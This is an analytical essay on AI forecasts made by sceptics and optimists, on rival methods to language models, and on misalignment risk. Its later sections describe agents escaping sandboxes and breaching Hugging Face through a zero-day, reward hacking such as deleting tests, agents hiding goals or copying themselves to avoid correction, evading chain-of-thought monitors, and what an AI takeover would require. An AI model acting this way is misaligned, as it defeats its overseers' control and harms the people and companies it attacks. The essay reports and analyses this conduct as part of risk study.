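- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that Marcus would have lost if AI succeeded at three of the tasks he listed, but Musk never accepted. The forecasting site Metaculus gives a 96% chance that AI will succeed at three or more before 2030 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

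Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, none involving robotics. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. The judges can count a task nobody has attempted if it looks feasible with about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work.

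| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists | Leading models accept video, but knowing when to laugh is hard to test | Within reach |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Models can take in a whole book at once | Probably met |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Search tools help, but one invention is a failure | Within reach |
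| Learn almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on unfamiliar grid games, which are simpler than most commercial games | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | A program can look up every case a model cites | Within reach |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Claude wrote a proof checker and proved it sound, but an expert supervised closely | Within reach |
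| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No comparable book so far | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No comparable screenplay so far | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Agents have produced major proofs alone, but the Riemann proof had a human guide | Disputed |
| Turn published proofs into checkable form | Models write long Lean proofs of new research | Probably met |

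If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, Brundage must win all eight of the other tasks. Even with a 90% chance on each, he would have only a 43% chance of winning them all if the results were independent. His actual chance would be higher, because a better model would help with every task, but Marcus still has a real chance of winning. A Marcus win would be little evidence about whether AI can match ordinary people, however, because by the two men's own count, ordinary adults could do only four of the tasks.

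### How the optimists did

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* scored forecasts by many people and found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. She points out that this is partly a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic results soon are more likely to publish predictions about the near future.

Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025, but it was not. He then said that digital superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure". The end of 2026 is less than four weeks away. Sam Altman had written that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport found no agents outside programming that matched the coding agents, and he describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to select a value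 from a drop-down menu.

Other optimists foresaw the right developments but expected them too soon. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis less than 11 months after that deadline. Another forecaster predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, by the end of 2025. The best score then was 37.2%, but Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, a prediction Taylor marks as false in any sense that matters. Only four months later, Karpathy put the share of his own code written by AI at about 80%.

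A few optimists were right or too cautious. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, and METR's time horizons had passed that length by February, though only at a 50% success rate. Ryan Greenblatt expected METR's time horizons to double about every 170 days, but they have been doubling in less than 130 days.

### The scores

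| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | Text will never teach a model that an object moves with its table | Never | Failed |
| LeCun, May 2023 | Nobody sensible will use autoregressive LLMs | May 2028 | Open, likely to fail |
| LeCun, January 2025 | A new paradigm will emerge | 2028–2030 | Open |
| LeCun, May 2026 | The industry will recognise the shift | Early 2027 | Open, with no clear test |
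| LeCun, May 2026 | Demonstrations of world models in three fields | May–November 2027 | Open |
| LeCun, June 2026 | Higher prices, lower costs or a burst bubble | None | Too vague |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Too vague |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI will pass at most two of five tests | 2029 | Open, likely to fail |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will reason unreliably and invent facts | GPT-4's release | Borne out |
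| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4's output won't reliably feed other programs | GPT-4's release | Borne out, but soon out of date |
| Marcus, December 2022 | The field will shift from pure scaling to combined methods | 2032 | Open, on course |
| Marcus, December 2024 | No AGI, and invented facts will persist | End of 2025 | Borne out |
| Marcus, December 2024 | Gains mainly where synthetic data is good | End of 2025 | Borne out |
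| Marcus, December 2024 | AI valuations could start to fall | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Marcus, December 2024 | AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Marcus, December 2025 | Home robots will be mostly demonstrations | End of 2026 | Holding |
| Marcus, December 2025 | No AGI | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Failed |
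| McLau, 2024 | An o-series model will solve a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Failed outside coding |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Failed |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models will work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Borne out |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI will match Nobel winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |

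### Which kinds of claim held up

The sceptics have done worst when they named a particular task. LeCun's table is one example, and the lists of GPT's mistakes that Marcus used to publish are another. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in 2022 that later versions had quickly fixed most of those mistakes. Taylor made a similar error with a word puzzle. She thought that even if models solved it, they would probably fail a similar puzzle that people find easy. She later wrote that she had underestimated reasoning models.

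Marcus replied to Alexander that the individual answers had improved, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. That is reasonable after one or two fixes, but the claim gets weaker each time models stop failing on a sceptic's own examples, because people can only observe an underlying problem through its symptoms.

His forecasts about reliability have a much better record, partly because of how he words them. "Hallucinations will continue to haunt generative AI" is true whether a model invents a fact in one answer out of ten or one out of ten thousand. A predicted error rate would have been a real test. Still, he was right about how long unreliability would keep agents out of ordinary office jobs, which many companies got wrong.

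Claims about the physical world have held up best. LeCun's complaint that we still lack useful household robots and Level 5 cars remained true when he repeated it in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). A useful household robot would be easy to recognise, so this success isn't due to clever wording. But the lack of one is evidence against every current method, including LeCun's own.

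Marcus has been right every year so far that AGI would not arrive. This record reveals little about whether language models can lead to AGI, because the same prediction would be right every year until AGI arrived. The optimists' missed predictions are more informative. Results that a program or an answer key could check, such as a famous proof or an exam score, usually came about a year after the predicted date. General superiority over people, which Musk predicted, still hasn't happened, though his date has passed.

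## How far the rival methods have come against language models

Most of the successors that sceptics propose now exist in some working form. The table compares them with language models. It leaves out hybrids built around a language model, because many of the best results would otherwise appear in two rows.

| Method | Range of tasks | Best demonstrated result | Data | Money | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
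| Language models | Writing, code, mathematics, images, computer use | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a human guide and Lean | Tens of trillions of tokens | Hundreds of billions of dollars or more | Chatbots, coding agents |
| JEPA world models | Short robot tasks, simulated mazes | Moving objects in unfamiliar laboratories | A million hours of video, 62 hours of robot recordings | Over $1 billion (AMI) | None from AMI |
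| Reinforcement learning from scratch | One game or simulation at a time | Superhuman chess and Go | Millions of self-played games | $1.1 billion (Ineffable) | None from Ineffable |
| Program synthesis | Grid puzzles, equations, spreadsheets | 13% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles | A few examples per task | Undisclosed (Ndea) | Flash Fill in Excel |
| Other neurosymbolic systems | Fields with explicit rules | Tower of Hanoi with a simulated robot | Recorded examples plus written rules | No separate figure | Few outside language-model products |

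Language models are far ahead in the range of tasks they can handle, which matters most for a claim about general intelligence. JEPA planners and program synthesizers need much less task-specific data. World models that generate scenes, such as Waymo's and Tesla's driving simulators, are closer to commercial use than JEPA.

None of the rival methods has yet shown the range that language models had by 2020, when GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task. A method that starts narrow may still broaden, as the transformer did after it was introduced in 2017 as a design for translating text.

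### Whether the systems of 2026 are still language models

Leading systems now combine text prediction with reinforcement learning (RL), tools, saved notes and sometimes a proof checker. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the current paradigm as training large transformers to predict data, with "some RL tuning" and simple ways of using more computation to answer a question. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 fit this description, though "some" may understate how much RL they use. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

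These systems still count as language models if the test is whether their central component is a network pretrained to predict tokens. That network writes the notes, chooses the tools and composes the proofs. It is harder to decide whether their success shows that language models were enough or that developers had to add the sceptics' ideas.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a good case that language models were enough. He argues that the other techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. History gives his argument some support. Proof checkers and reinforcement learning are decades old, and before developers combined them with pretrained networks, they produced specialized systems such as AlphaZero.

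The sceptics can reply with data from Pachocki's company, OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149, while GPT-4.5 was a better predictor, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

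GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o through better prediction, while o3 scored 22 points higher through reinforcement learning and long reasoning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. Sceptics can argue that models improved so much because developers adopted the reinforcement learning, search and explicit checking that Sutton, Chollet and Marcus had called for.

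The sceptics are right that prediction alone was not enough. But the strong claim is also that AGI needs a different foundation, and developers added all of these methods to language models. OpenAI had also worked on reinforcement learning since its early years, so it had little need for the sceptics to suggest it.

### Removing one part at a time

One way to divide the credit is an ablation, in which researchers remove a component and see what the system loses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that everything else has to stay the same, including the model, the tasks and the scoring. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is only roughly an ablation of reinforcement learning, since o3 also uses far more computation on each answer.

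Researchers have run cleaner tests on harnesses. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), removing memory lowered an agent's average score from 83.1 to 77.3. Keeping the memory but replacing the specialised procedure for updating it with a generic one lowered the score more, to 73.4.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its harness stores verified rules about the agent's surroundings, such as side effects that a tool doesn't report. Without these rules, the share of tasks the agent completed safely fell from 75% to 40%, and without a record of the current state of the world, it fell from 75% to 65%. LeCun and Marcus both call for something close to explicit rules about the effects of actions, so this result favours the sceptics. However, the test used only GLM-5.3-Flash, and a stronger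 model might infer more of the rules itself.

Other additions matter less. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tested an agent on 93 tasks that each involved several applications. The agent's score fell 6.6 percentage points when the harness kept only the latest screenshot and 5.5 points when it kept every screenshot, so the agent did better with a selective memory than with a large one. On other sets of about 50 tasks, removing the checks before or after an action reduced the number of completed tasks by only two or three. Each test ran once, so those small losses could be due to chance.

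Formal checking also has limits. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which five language models turned written descriptions of games into formal models that a planner could use. Of 135 formal models, 134 passed a strict automatic check, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. Some of the others may be reasonable alternatives, but passing the check didn't show that a language model had described the right game.

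All of these experiments kept the language model. Removing it would reduce the scores to about zero, because nothing would be left to read the notes or use the tools, but removing any other essential part of a system would do the same. Credit can't be divided among parts that depend on each other. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks alone, 30% with a harness, 40% with reinforcement learning and 80% with both. Removing reinforcement learning from the full system lowers the score by 50 points and removing the harness lowers it by 40, for a total of 90, although the two together added only 60.

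Replacing the language model would be more informative than deleting it. Researchers could keep the added tools, memory and reinforcement learning, and substitute a network trained on video or its own experience with the same amount of computation. If the strong claim is right, the new system should eventually do at least as well. If the moderate claim is right, replacing the pretrained model should sharply reduce performance, and so should removing the additions. Nobody appears to have run this test on a broad set of tasks. The existing evidence favours the moderate claim, because reinforcement learning on written problems has depended on pretraining to get its first rewards.

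### Where the gains came from

Developers can improve a model by using more computation or by using it better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much each contributes. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is the computation used to train it, and $b$ captures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. This gave a $k$ of about 0.168, while $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

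$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$$

The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, of which about 0.3 would have come without any extra computation. The remaining 0.25 would take about 4.5 times as much computation each year. These figures are very uncertain, and estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from a factor of 1 (no gain) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

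Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心, and says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

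If scale alone explained progress, $b$ would stay constant. Its rise counts against the view that developers need only build bigger models. But $b$ covers anything that gets more out of the same computation, and most of the known improvements are changes to language models. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many from the Chinese DeepSeek and Kimi models. One lets each token use only 8 of 256 specialised parts of a layer, and another trains the model to predict several tokens at once. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may come from better data, which improves a language model without giving it a new foundation.

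Progress in pretraining has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025, then fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2. This counts against the view that pretraining was nearly exhausted. However, OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, and newer models train more on code. Progress on ECI has not sped up nearly as much.

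*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimates how fast models would improve if pretraining did not. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public parameters and measured how well the pretrained network behind each one predicted new text. Among models that predicted equally well, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction, most likely later training. The result was similar whether he tested prediction on code or web text. Ivanov warns that it may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

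The timing of faster progress also suggests that reinforcement learning mattered. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. He suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. Under both explanations, the faster progress came from building on language models.

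### Whether language models starved the alternatives

Chollet complains that language models drew money and talent away from other ideas. In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said that investors had put "literally hundreds of billions" into an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). O'Brien says investors have committed trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. AMI and Ineffable have together raised a little over $2 billion, about 1% of $200 billion, the low end of LeCun's figure.

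These totals exaggerate the difference in research funding. Much of the money for language models pays for data centres that serve customers. Large companies also fund rival methods internally, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2 and Google with Genie 3. Reinforcement learning from scratch also had generous support before ChatGPT, since DeepMind spent much of the 2010s on it.

The rivals' budgets are also large by the standards of early language models. Each of the two companies has raised about $1 billion, the amount Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the year before GPT-3. They can now afford a large training run. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, so at $2 an hour, $10^{25}$ operations would cost about $14 million. That number of operations is a tenth of $10^{26}$, and most of this year's Claude models took fewer than $10^{26}$ to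 train.

But that pays for only one run, and most of the expense is in finding out what to run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the computation required doubled each year. AMI has to make the equivalent discoveries for JEPA with far fewer people and processors.

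Some researchers have started to move from language models to rival methods. O'Brien describes Louis Castricato, who left Brown University in his eighth year of studying language models to found Overworld, a world-model company. Castricato said that fundamental research on language models was over and "now it's just applications". That claim is hard to reconcile with the sudden fall in pretraining losses.

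### What a fair race would need

Even when each method gets the same budget, the comparison depends on the size of that budget, because some methods improve more with scale than others. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced. The transformer was six times as efficient at about $10^{15}$ operations and 28 times as efficient at $10^{17}$. At the scale researchers used when they introduced it in 2017, it was an estimated 91 times as efficient. A small-scale comparison would therefore have correctly favored the transformer but greatly understated its advantage at larger scales.

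A race run at small scale would sometimes pick the wrong winner. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some innovations help little at small scale, or even make a model worse. Suppose a rival is half as efficient as a language model at $10^{22}$ operations, but this ratio grows by 50% with every tenfold increase in computation. The rival would still be behind at $10^{23}$ but ahead by $10^{24}$. The organisers should therefore test each method at several sizes and compare how fast the methods improve. They should also give every team similar resources for preliminary experiments, and count any pretrained networks a team borrows.

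The choice of tasks matters just as much, because exams in English would favour language models and moving a cup to match a photograph would favour JEPA. *Tiresias* (2026) offers one shared test, in which a system must produce a series of actions from an image and a written instruction. It compares four approaches, including controllers that act directly and systems with a separate world model. The ARC-AGI-3 games would make a good second test, because they need neither language nor a robot and they measure how much experience a player uses. AMI, Ineffable and Oak Lab appear not to have published scores on these games.

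## Whether the limits of language models would lower or raise misalignment risk

If another method overtakes language models, people will still have to control the systems it produces. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and many researchers fear that a capable enough one could take power from people or kill them. LeCun and Steven Byrnes both think that LLMs will fall short of AGI, but they disagree almost completely about the danger. LeCun told Fortune that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026). Byrnes puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, according to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*.

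### More time to prepare

The simplest reason to think these limits would lower risk is that they would delay AGI. If more scale and more reinforcement learning (RL) can't produce AGI, no company will create it by accident in its next big training run, because someone first has to find a new idea and make it work. Until then, people can get used to powerful but limited systems. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) doubts that transformers will transform the world on their own, and hopes they become as capable as possible short of that point, because society can adapt to them and learn from them.

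A lack of physical skill would also limit the damage a misaligned AI could do. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. An AI that can't do simple physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, would need people for a long time, although it could still try to gain power over them.

How much delay to expect is another matter. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $t$ years will probably last about $t$ more. If the last great advance came $t$ years ago, the chance of another within $x$ years is

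$$P=\frac{x}{t+x}$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so an equally important advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. AGI could therefore arrive in the early 2030s even if it requires a new paradigm.

The rule is crude, and its result depends on which advance one starts from. The chance reaches 25% in eight months if one counts from the first reasoning models in 2024, but in about 20 years if one counts from the multilayer networks of 1967. Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on the rule. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the big laboratories already have the chips to scale up whatever comes next.

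LeCun also claims that his systems would be controllable. He considers LLMs "intrinsically unsafe", according to Video Highlight. His proposed machine would instead choose its actions by minimising cost functions, some of which its designers would fix in advance. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes recalls replying that this leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The main objection is that the machine would minimise the cost functions its designers wrote, which may differ from what they meant, and a very capable planner would be good at finding plans where the two differ.

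### A successor that learns from reward

The successor to language models that Sutton proposes would learn from the consequences of its actions. In their paper on the era of experience, Silver and Sutton accept that this would increase some risks. An agent that acts alone for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also expect benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. If it pursued the wrong goal, such as making far too many paperclips, people could correct the reward by trial and error before it did much harm. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which might slow down AI self-improvement.

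Byrnes answered the argument about correction by predicting that correction will work only until an agent becomes good enough at planning to anticipate it. Developers already train an agent, watch what it does, and, if they don't like the result, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to produce impressive and profitable systems in the meantime. But an agent that expects its programmers to change its goal has a reason to hide what it is doing, or to copy itself somewhere they can't reach. Once an agent can plan this way, its good behaviour no longer shows that the reward is right.

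Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant illustrates the problem. Byrnes points out that if its reward depends on the steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could earn a high reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. Silver and Sutton would let the user's dissatisfaction change the reward. That would stop the agent from using the paint shaker, but it would work less well against an agent that could control what the user reports.

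Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that a language model would be safer than a reward-trained agent because pretraining turns observations into behaviour. If people in the training text answer a polite question politely, the model does so too, without needing a reason. A reward-trained agent would only learn a fact about people. In Byrnes's example, an agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it will not want to queue unless it already wants ice cream. By the same reasoning, it could watch many acts of kindness and learn only what kindness achieves.

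He illustrates how much LLMs owe to pretraining with some guessed figures for the chance that a model produces a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If the real figures are similar, later training mostly selects among habits that came from people.

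But selection can favour the wrong habits. Suppose that after pretraining, 36% of a model's behaviour is reliably kind, 4% is kind only until betrayal is advantageous, and 60% is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes the last group but leaves the ratio between the first two at nine to one, because raters can't tell them apart. Byrnes fears that RL with verifiable rewards then increases the share of conditional kindness, since it favours whatever succeeds. He cites reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted to using training environments that rewarded cheating.

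Developers can repair such environments, and they have a commercial reason to, since customers don't want a coding agent that passes tests by deleting them. A comment on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton suggests that developers may have to solve this kind of cheating anyway to build highly capable systems. Commercial pressure should lead them to fix the cheating that customers notice. Byrnes is concerned about the cheating that goes unnoticed, because a reward based on observed behaviour is the same for an agent that avoids doing wrong and one that avoids getting caught.

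Byrnes's argument is much stronger for some successors to language models than for others. It fits the kind of agent Sutton proposes, which would get all its goals from reward. It fits less well if the successor contains a pretrained language model, as several of the best robot controllers already do. Chollet's short programs and Marcus's explicit rules might be easier to inspect than today's networks, as long as they stayed short. No system of the kind Byrnes fears exists yet, so his case rests on theory and on evidence from much weaker RL agents.

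### Reasoning that people can read

Language models have another safety advantage that a successor might lack, which is that people can normally read some of their reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it has to use written text as working memory for long chains of reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can normally understand this text because the model learned to write from people.

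Developers can therefore have a program read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Models about to misbehave have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". The 2025 paper, with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes this monitoring as one useful layer of protection among several. Monitoring can miss dangerous acts that need little reasoning, and a model may write down only the harmless part of its thinking.

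Korbak and colleagues also warn that this advantage is fragile. If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning need not stay in plain English. If developers also reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to leave out reasoning that doesn't. Researchers are already experimenting with networks that pass strings of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words.

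*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains what the reader would need to reach the same answer. The paper describes current models as typically monitorable on tasks that require written reasoning. Its tests measure how models reason by default, so they would not show whether a model could hide its reasoning if it had a motive.

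The leading proposals for a successor would deliberately give up much of this advantage. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to discover more efficient ones. LeCun's machine would also plan without words. People could still learn something from the numbers inside these systems. Researchers have found, for example, that the upper levels of H-JEPA track a simulated robot's position in a maze, but an intention to deceive would be far harder to find than a position.

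Language models could also lose the advantage of readable reasoning, which makes them safer than a successor only as long as developers preserve it. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The shorthand is harmless, but it shows that a model under pressure to solve problems doesn't always keep to ordinary English.

### How quickly a successor could arrive

Delay would be less useful if the successor then arrived with little warning, as Byrnes (2025) expects in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks it will take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first results that make the new method look relevant to AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects it to take at most two calendar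 years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run is enough.

He bases this on how the two kinds of system learn. A language model easily gains a great deal of human knowledge through imitation, so it becomes useful early, but further progress is then harder. An agent that has to work everything out for itself will look unimpressive for years, but if it can reach human level unaided, the same process should carry it further. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to surpass everyone.

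The new method might also need few chips. If the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is a rough guess, twenty years of life comes to about $6\times10^{23}$ operations. At current prices for Nvidia's processors, that much computation would cost just under $1 million. Byrnes expects training to cost much less. He thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, and that a full training run might take a couple of weeks. Governments that watch only the largest data centres would miss most of these groups.

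Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, disagrees about the speed. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that a new method would produce worse systems before it produced a full AGI, and that developers would probably use language models as a component of it. People would therefore have warning before AGI arrived. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also finds Byrnes's reasons for expecting so little research unconvincing. So far, the rivals to language models have developed gradually, as Greenblatt describes. JEPA, for example, has gone from moving cups to longer tasks over a year and a half, mostly in published papers. This is also consistent with Byrnes's view, because he expects the successor to look unimpressive at this stage.

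In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a simple idea could stay hidden despite large rewards for finding it. The hypothesis then had a $1 million prize and no proof, and he suggested that the proof might turn out not to be especially intricate. Claude and Alpöge's proof is 17.4 million lines long, which counts slightly against the comparison, although a shorter proof may exist. Claude's contribution counts more against Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. If a model can contribute important ideas to a proof like this one, it may also help to find a new learning algorithm.

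*Beliefs and position mid 2026* predicts transformative AI in two to ten years, with the shorter end more likely because language models will speed up the search for the systems that replace them. Sceptics who accept this can't count on much delay, even if they are right that no language model will ever be an AGI.

### Harm from systems short of AGI

An AI system doesn't need every human ability to do serious harm, though the argument so far has assumed that the danger starts with AGI. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current AI progress models* (2025) predicts that scaled-up language models won't become AGI but will be "monstrously capable in some ways". Such a system might take hours to complete a familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, and still be unable to come up with a new idea.

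In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been running in a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them isolated. Scientific American reports that they found weaknesses in it without human help, including a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw unknown to the software's owner). This gave them access to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident the day before, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had paused work on that model.

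LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. Constantin reports that LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed the laboratories. In his view, the agents did what people asked them to do, and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

He has a point about the sandboxes, because a machine with no internet connection can't attack another company online, whatever the model's goals. But defenders have no patch for a zero-day vulnerability, so "totally preventable" is too strong for any sandbox that relied on the vulnerable software. Breaking into another company also doesn't seem to count as doing what people asked, unless any method that completes the task is acceptable. OpenAI said afterwards that it needed to improve the model's alignment as well as its security and monitoring.

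LeCun's explanation is not very reassuring, even if he is right about the cause. A leading AI company built a sandbox that its own agents could escape, and he says that many laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. The same laboratories might one day have to contain a more capable successor. An outside expert told Scientific American that such unforeseen events would become more common, and that other companies may have been less open about theirs.

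The same skills can help defenders. According to Axios, OpenAI argued that models good at hacking could find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them, and Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Neither point depends on whether language models will lead to AGI.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. One danger is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they may learn to get high scores without helping. This danger comes from methods that companies use now, so it doesn't depend on anyone inventing a successor to language models.

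To take over, a system with the gaps that the sceptics describe would need to break into computers, persuade people, earn money and keep a plan going, but it would not need to drive a car or write a great novel. Language models already have the skills for the first three to some degree, but the fourth is a reason to doubt that they could take over. The longest time horizon METR has measured is about 27 hours, at a 50% success rate, whereas a takeover might take months and require the lasting learning that models lack. Byrnes makes a similar point in a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). Chess engines get better every year, but nobody expects them to take over the world, because they lack other abilities that matter. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that can write software and hack into companies, because it has more of those abilities than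 a chess engine does.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that language models have a 60% chance of reaching AGI first, and that the risk of catastrophe is then 10%. Otherwise a successor gets there first, with a risk of 20%. The total risk is

$$0.6\times10\%+0.4\times20\%=14\%$$

If language models can't reach AGI, their successor will certainly get there first, and the total risk rises from 14% to 20% if nothing else changes. Ruling out language models lowers the total only if the extra time cuts the successor's risk below 14%.

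Call the probability that language models come first $p$, the risk if they do $r_L$, and the risk from a successor $r_S$. The successor's risk then has to fall by a fraction of

$$p\left(1-\frac{r_L}{r_S}\right)$$

In the example this is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), or 30%. The table keeps $p$ at 60% and varies the two risks.

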